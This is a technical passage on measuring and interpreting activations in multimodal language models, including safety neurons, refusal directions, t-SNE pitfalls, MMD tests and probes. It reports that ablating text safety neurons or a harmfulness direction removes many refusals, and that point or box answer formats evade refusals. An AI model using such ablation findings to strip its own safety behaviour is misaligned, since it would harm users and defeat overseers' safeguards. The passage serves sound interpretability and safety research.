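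The search for visual safety neurons paired pictures with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture was harmful. It found zero to nine neurons per model. Replacing the text neurons' values lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, while replacing the visual neurons' values changed refusals by about one point. When a harmful picture came with the neutral instruction, replacing the text neurons' values still lowered refusals by 20 points on average. Replacing the visual neurons' values had inconsistent effects, from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 24. Refusals of harmful pictures therefore depended partly on neurons that Li and colleagues had found using text alone.

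Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures used in the search even though none of its visual neurons passed the test, so a lack of such neurons doesn't mean that a model ignores harm in images. The relevant information may be spread over many neurons that each have a small effect. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the 50 directions that best separated harmful from harmless pictures lowered refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 for random directions. For text, removing five directions lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 50 lowered them by only 6. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures, so the few visual neurons that did pass in other models may reflect that dataset's style.

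In some models, the text neurons mainly affect the wording of a refusal. When Li and colleagues replaced these neurons' values in Qwen3.5-9B, standard phrases such as "I cannot" became much rarer, but the model still declined most of the requests with different wording. A test based on the first word alone would have overstated the change in behaviour.

Earlier plots of MiniGPT-v2 showed that harmful and harmless pictures can form clear clusters at the last token. These clusters could come from a few influential neurons, a signal spread over dozens of directions, or differences between the pictures that do not affect refusal.

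### Readable, used and decisive information

These experiments require distinguishing whether information in the activations is readable, used or decisive. It is readable if a classifier can recover it from the activations for new inputs. It is used if changing only that information in the activation changes the scores from which the model chooses its words. It is decisive if that change also alters the answer.

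The emotion in a speaker's voice is an example of information that can be read from a model's activations but is barely used in its answers. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked five audio models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The models answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average. A linear classifier trained on the activations at the same position reached 75.2%, even for speakers absent from its training data.

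The geometry of the last layer helps to explain how this is possible. A choice between four options depends only on three differences between their scores. If the rows of $C$ are the three directions that determine these differences, any activation $x$ splits into a part $x_{\parallel}$ within their span and a part $x_{\perp}$ at right angles to it:

$$C x = C(x_{\parallel} + x_{\perp}) = C x_{\parallel}$$

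When activations have 4,096 dimensions, 4,093 independent directions can't affect which of the four options scores highest. Happy and sad recordings could form two perfectly separate clusters along any of these directions without changing the model's answer.

Information in those directions in earlier layers could still affect the answer through later layers, so Peng and Nuchged tested this too. They paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions. In a middle or late layer, they found the four directions that best revealed the emotion, excluding those that set the answer scores, and copied the activation's position along them from one recording to the other. This changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than using random directions, while copying along the directions that set the answer scores changed it up to 36.3 points more often.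 The emotion might still affect the answer through a combination of more than four directions.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case in OLMo-2-1B, a small text model. A probe could read an estimate of the hidden state behind a sequence of symbols, but the intervention failed even when it replaced the whole activation.

DeSTA2.5 used the harmful-versus-harmless direction at layer 20, but that direction did not decide whether it refused. Removing it lowered the refusal margin by 6.03, yet none of the refusals became a harmful answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the corresponding direction at layer 16 was decisive for most requests. Removing it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers, while removing a random direction turned none. At layer 8 of the same model, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable, but removing the direction there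 hardly changed the refusal margin.

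## What should be measured alongside the plot?

Interventions test what a model uses, but claims about where its activations lie also need measurements in the original 4,096 dimensions, because t-SNE distorts the map. Some recent papers already treat the map as an illustration. *AudioTETRIS* (2026) maps the sounds of a sentence at layers 4, 16 and 28 of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, but uses separate statistics to support its claim that the middle layer groups them best. *FOCUS* (2026), a robotics paper, describes its maps of two input types as supporting diagnostics and relies on task performance instead.

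### Do the groups differ at all?

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of points would be if both came from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed one based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $n$ typed questions with activations $x_i$ and their spoken versions $y_i$, one estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left[k(x_i,x_j) + k(y_i,y_j) - k(x_i,y_j) - k(x_j,y_i)\right]$$

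Here $k$ measures the similarity of two activations, usually with a bell curve, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The formula subtracts the average similarity between modalities from the average similarity within them. With this bell curve, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the test can also detect differences in spread or shape. The estimate varies around the true value and can be slightly negative. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sets the width $\sigma$ to the median distance between all the points, a common choice.

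To judge the result, the researcher shuffles the modality labels many times and recomputes the MMD. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) gives the formula for the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the test controls the rate of false alarms if the labels are exchangeable when there is no real difference. An ordinary shuffle can put both versions of a matched question in the same group, which never happens in the real data. It is better to toss a coin for each question and swap its two labels on heads. The formula above leaves out the comparison of a question with its own recording, so the matching doesn't bias it.

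A small p-value doesn't mean a large difference. In the earlier example with 200 questions per modality and means 16 apart, the squared MMD is only about 0.019 with the kernel width set to the median distance. Shuffled labels would give values within roughly 0.0001 of zero, so the test would detect the difference easily. The 0.019 is hard to interpret by itself because, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, values from different kernels aren't comparable. The median distance usually changes from layer to layer, and the kernel changes with it, so a rising MMD across layers isn't evidence of a growing gap.

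Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) values are safer to compare within one layer than across layers, provided the kernel stays fixed. *Hopscotch* (2025) removed attention blocks from LLaMA-3.1-8B and compared the resulting activations with those of the original model. At layer 19, the MMD was 0.26 after simple removal and 0.11 when the method also rescaled the remaining parts.

A large p-value doesn't prove that the groups are the same. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) notes that, for model outputs, the test can miss differences that the chosen similarity measure doesn't capture.

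### How large is the difference?

Different measures of size can make the same data look very different. The table applies four of them to the same artificial example, with means 16 or 4 apart.

| Measure | Means 16 apart | Means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score by modality | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Share of variance between the two means | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of the ten nearest neighbours from the other modality | about 1% | about 44% |
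| Accuracy of the best flat boundary | nearly 100% | 98% |

In the first column, almost every neighbour comes from the same modality, yet modality accounts for only 1.5% of the variance. A paper should report both the share of same-modality neighbours and the silhouette score. Both are correct, but the first alone would suggest a sharp divide between modalities, while the second alone would suggest almost none.

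The silhouette score has to be computed on the original activations. *Neighborhood Feature Pooling for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) prints the score under each t-SNE plot, with values from 0.30 to 0.45 for the methods it discusses, and uses the same seed and settings for every plot. *Stochastic gradient descent estimation of generalized matrix factorization models* (2024) instead computes it on the t-SNE map, so the score includes the map's exaggeration. The same paper notes that the score favours round clusters and can miss well-separated groups of other shapes, a weakness that neighbour measures don't have.

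Biologists have a similar problem when two laboratory techniques measure the same kinds of cell. *scTrilemma* (2026) combines a silhouette score, a measure of how mixed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours are, and the share of variance between the techniques' means:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_m n_m \|\bar{r}_m - \bar{r}\|^2}{\sum_i \|r_i - \bar{r}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{r}_m$ is the mean of the $n_m$ points from technique $m$ and $\bar{r}$ is the overall mean. It computes all three within groups of the same cell type from the same donor, much as one could compare typed and spoken questions within a topic. It also warns that good mixing can have a bad cause, such as a method that blurs real differences between cells. Typed and spoken questions would likewise mix perfectly if the activation hardly depended on the question.

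The plot should be accompanied by a measure of how well the activations match by content. *LASA* (2026) computes two silhouette scores at every layer of a language model, one with texts grouped by language and one with texts grouped by meaning. If the same questions are both spoken and typed, a simpler check is to find the typed question whose activation is nearest to that of each spoken question and see whether it is the same question. With 100 questions, a random choice would be correct 1% of the time. A high match rate shows that the activations capture shared content across the two forms, even if a constant offset keeps them in separate clusters.

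### A good example, with one reservation

Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, reported a nearest-neighbour statistic alongside their plots. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni to rate the sentiment of video clips from −3 to +3, then used PCA and t-SNE to plot the final-layer activation at the last token for 600 test clips. The colours, which represented sentiment, ran smoothly from negative to positive. To check this pattern, they found each clip's ten nearest neighbours in the original activation space and averaged the difference in sentiment rating between the clip and its neighbours. The average was 0.950, compared with 1.896 when the ratings were shuffled. It was also about half the shuffled value with 5 or 20 neighbours.

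The statistic does not require clusters, so it suits a property that varies gradually. The shuffled ratings provide the baseline needed to interpret the value of 0.950.

Wen and Tan conclude that the *pretrained* model already arranges its inputs by sentiment. Their measurement doesn't support this, because they had already trained the model to predict sentiment from the same activation. Repeating the measurement on the model before that training would show whether they are right. The statistic also can't show which modality the sentiment came from. In their comparison, a version that received only the transcript predicted the ratings more accurately than one that also received video and sound.

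### Can a property be read from new inputs?

With so few points in 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary fits any labelling, as in the SARSteer plot, so a probe's accuracy on its own training data proves nothing. To fit 200 activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, the boundary has to satisfy

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 200$$

This system has 200 equations and 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 entries of $w$ and the constant $b$). If none of the points lies in the flat space through the others, a solution exists for *every* choice of labels.

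The probe has to predict labels for inputs it hasn't seen. If the training data contains the typed version of a question and the test data contains the spoken version, the probe may just recognise the question. Holding out whole topics prevents this and also tests whether the probe has learned something more general than, say, words about weapons. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) takes a related approach to small datasets, leaving out one category at a time when it computes silhouette scores.

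Small test sets need a baseline too, because a probe that guesses will get at least 14 of 20 inputs right about 6% of the time. It is better to hold out each topic in turn, pool the predictions, and repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) makes this shuffled-label comparison for its probes, including one on layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

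A probe can also miss information that is there. In the example with means 4 apart, a simple classifier that estimates the two means from 160 questions per modality would be only about 84% accurate on new questions. The best boundary would be much more accurate, but noise in thousands of dimensions throws off the classifier's estimate of the direction between the means.

For harmfulness, the most informative approach is to train the probe on typed questions and test it on spoken questions about other topics. If the probe scores harmful spoken questions higher than harmless ones but classifies nearly all of them as harmless, the speech activations have shifted along a direction that text and speech share, as the activations for languages with little training data did.

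### Measures that follow the layers

Researchers often compare layers using one score per layer. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to compare spoken and written versions of the same sentences in 30 languages. SVCCA first reduces each set of activations to the directions that explain 90% of its variance. It then finds a weighted combination of the speech directions and another of the text directions whose values correlate as strongly as possible across sentences. It repeats this for further pairs of combinations and averages the correlations to get the score.

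In all three models studied, speech and text became less similar in the first layers and then more similar with depth. In SALMONN, the only one built on a decoder-only language model, the similarity levelled off and fell slightly towards the final layers. In SALMONN and one other model, a written sentence was usually more similar to its closest written translation than to a recording of itself. These results are for activations averaged over each input, so last-token activations could behave differently.

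Like CKA, SVCCA is unaffected by a constant shift between the two sets, so it can't measure the gap that a t-SNE plot seems to show. It can also be high for unrelated data. With 100 questions and 60 directions kept per modality, for example, the centred values can vary in only 99 dimensions across the questions. The two 60-dimensional subspaces must therefore share at least 21 dimensions, so at least 21 of the 60 correlations are exactly 1, whatever the activations are. Lee and colleagues use random vectors of the same size as a baseline. Shuffling which recording goes with which text would be stricter, because it leaves the activations themselves unchanged.

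*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) reports three other measures alongside t-SNE maps of the first, middle and last layers. It studies image and text tokens in LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, which both use a 32-layer language model.

The first is a linearity score, based on a method called Procrustes analysis. It measures how well a single matrix $A$ can turn the activations at one layer into those at the next. If $\tilde{T}_i$ holds the centred text activations at layer $i$, scaled to a total size of one, the score is

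$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde{T}_i A - \tilde{T}_{i+1}\|^2$$

Both models scored close to 1 for text and images. The text scores were almost guaranteed because the analysis covered only 1,563 text tokens in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer tokens than dimensions, some matrix $A$ fits exactly unless tokens duplicate one another, just as a probe can fit any labels. The image scores are more informative because the 21,964 image tokens far outnumber the dimensions.

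Anisotropy is the share of the variance that lies along the direction in which the activations vary most. When it is high, one property or one very large coordinate may dominate the distances in a t-SNE plot.

The intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the points spread over locally. It uses the ratio $\mu$ of each point's distance to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of points with a ratio below $\mu$, the dimension is

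$$d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20, where a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. Text tokens in both models settled at about 20 dimensions after the first few layers.

None of the three measures compares the modalities with each other. The linearity score relates successive layers within one modality, and the other two describe the shape of a cloud of tokens. If the measures are computed separately for each modality, moving all the image tokens further from the text tokens would leave all three unchanged. They also cover tokens from only 16 inputs, so they provide little evidence about how whole questions differ. Hsu and colleagues supplemented their CKA scores with two more direct measures: a standardised distance between speech and text activations, and the average length of the vectors.

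### The same axes for every condition

Separate t-SNE maps have no common axes, but a fixed linear projection places all activations on the same axis. The researcher chooses a direction from reference data and computes where every other activation falls along it. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study a difference in refusals between answer formats. Five vision-language models often refused a harmful question about a picture when they had to answer in words, but complied when they had to mark the answer with a point or a box. On one set of directly harmful requests, the average refusal rate was 62.9% for answers in words and 19.4% for points or boxes.

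For the reference points they took the mean last-token activation over harmless text prompts, $\mu_0$, and over harmful ones, $\mu_1$. The position of an activation $h$ is

$$p(h) = \frac{(h - \mu_0) \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2}$$

so the average harmless prompt is at 0 and the average harmful one at 1. In VisionReasoner-7B, harmful requests for a point or box averaged 0.08, close to the harmless prompts. After training on refusals they averaged 0.49, while benign requests moved only from 0.04 to 0.11. Refusals of the directly harmful requests rose from 3.9% to 97.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B changed in the same way, from 0.23 to 0.56 for harmful requests and from 0.15 to 0.25 for benign ones.

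These numbers have a meaning that positions in a t-SNE plot lack, but the axis still needs checking. Shayegani and colleagues fitted the plane of their scatter plots separately for each version of the model, so the axes aren't fixed across training. Projecting the trained model's activations onto the original model's axes as well would help show whether the requests moved or the reference prompts did. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different datasets, so the direction may partly reflect style. A projection also hides any difference at right angles to the axis.

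An axis fitted to the same points it displays can show a gap between groups that come from the same distribution. For example, if two groups each contain 50 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in each dimension, their sample means will be about $\sqrt{4{,}096 \times 2/50} \approx 12.8$ apart by chance. Along the line through those means, the groups will look about 12.8 standard deviations apart, but new points from the same source will show no gap. The researcher should therefore fit the axis on some topics and plot the others.

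### Control plots

A plot comparing modalities is easier to interpret next to plots in which the modality stays the same. One control uses the same questions spoken in two synthetic voices. If the voices separate as clearly as speech and text do, the original plot is poor evidence of a difference between speech and text as such. Another control puts the same typed questions into two templates with differently worded instructions, which shows how much of the separation could come from formatting alone.

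The third control tests whether recognition errors cause the gap. The model transcribes each recording, and the researcher feeds the transcript back as typed text. If the transcripts cluster with the original typed questions and the recordings don't, misheard words aren't the cause. If the transcripts cluster with the recordings, misheard words may well be the cause.

Shuffled labels can be used to test plots as well as statistics. The researcher can colour the same map 20 times, once with the real labels and 19 times with labels swapped at random within pairs. A colleague who has never seen the data then tries to pick out the map with the real labels. Someone guessing at random would be right 5% of the time.

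Repeating the map with several seeds and perplexities shows which features persist. The affinities can narrow the range of perplexities before any map is made. Van der Hoorn and colleagues calculated precision, the share of affinity between points with the same label, for three well-separated groups of 50 points. It stayed at 1 up to a perplexity of 68, then fell to 0.92 at 80 and 0.37 at 149. With 100 questions per modality, perplexities of 10, 30 and 50 would be reasonable. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) adds checks on the map itself, including how many of each point's neighbours are preserved and which points contribute most to the remaining loss.

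### A protocol for 100 matched questions

Suppose a researcher has ten topics, each with five harmful questions and five similarly worded harmless ones. Each question exists as text and as speech, which gives 200 activations per layer. The model has 32 layers, and the researcher chooses layers 8, 16 and 24 before looking at any plot.

1. Run all the questions with the same instruction and the same final token. Check that the last-token vectors are identical before the first layer, or account for any position code.
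2. Run the typed questions again with a second instruction and the spoken ones with a second voice.
3. At each layer, compute the MMD between speech and text with 999 within-pair swaps. With three layers, a threshold of about 0.017 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.
4. Compute the silhouette score, the share of variance between the means and the share of the ten nearest neighbours from the other modality. Do the same for the two voices and the two instructions.
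5. Count how often a spoken question's nearest typed question is its own typed version.
6. Train a harmfulness probe on the typed questions from nine topics and test it on the spoken questions from the tenth. Repeat for every topic, then with shuffled labels.
7. Draw the t-SNE maps with five seeds and three perplexities, and a linear projection with axes fitted on half the topics.
8. Save the model's answers.

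| Result at one layer | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The MMD test finds no difference | 100 questions weren't enough to detect one with this kernel; the groups may still differ |
| The test finds a difference, but two voices or two instructions differ as much | The activations depend on the form of the prompt, but there is no evidence of a special gap between speech and text |
| Few neighbours from the other modality, silhouette near zero, smaller differences in the controls | A consistent gap that is small compared with the variation among questions |
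| Few neighbours from the other modality, silhouette above about 0.5, smaller differences in the controls | A large gap at this layer |
| Clear gap, but most spoken questions are nearest to their own typed version | The modalities differ in location and agree on content |
| The typed-question probe ranks and classifies spoken questions well | Both modalities share a readable signal that tracks harmfulness in these questions |
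| The probe ranks them well but classifies them badly | The signal is shared, but speech has shifted along it |
| Clusters change with the seed or perplexity while the measurements stay the same | The clusters are a product of the layout, and the measurements are the result to report |

The saved answers show whether the model refuses fewer spoken requests than text ones, and whether the requests it refuses lie in a different part of the plot from those it answers. A causal claim would still need an intervention, such as the removal tests on Qwen2.5-Omni.

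A published plot should come with enough detail for someone else to redraw it. *MCA* (2025), a paper on image search, reports a perplexity of 100, 1,000 steps, a seed of 42 and 300 points for each type of input, and uses the same sampled items for both models it compares. A plot of last-token activations should also come with the library and its version, the starting layout, the learning rate and any PCA or scaling applied beforehand. Readers also need the exact token position, the layer numbers, the model's layer count, and whether "final layer" activations were taken before or after the last rescaling. The inputs should be documented with the full prompt for each modality, the voice or speech synthesiser, the input lengths and the number of inputs left out.
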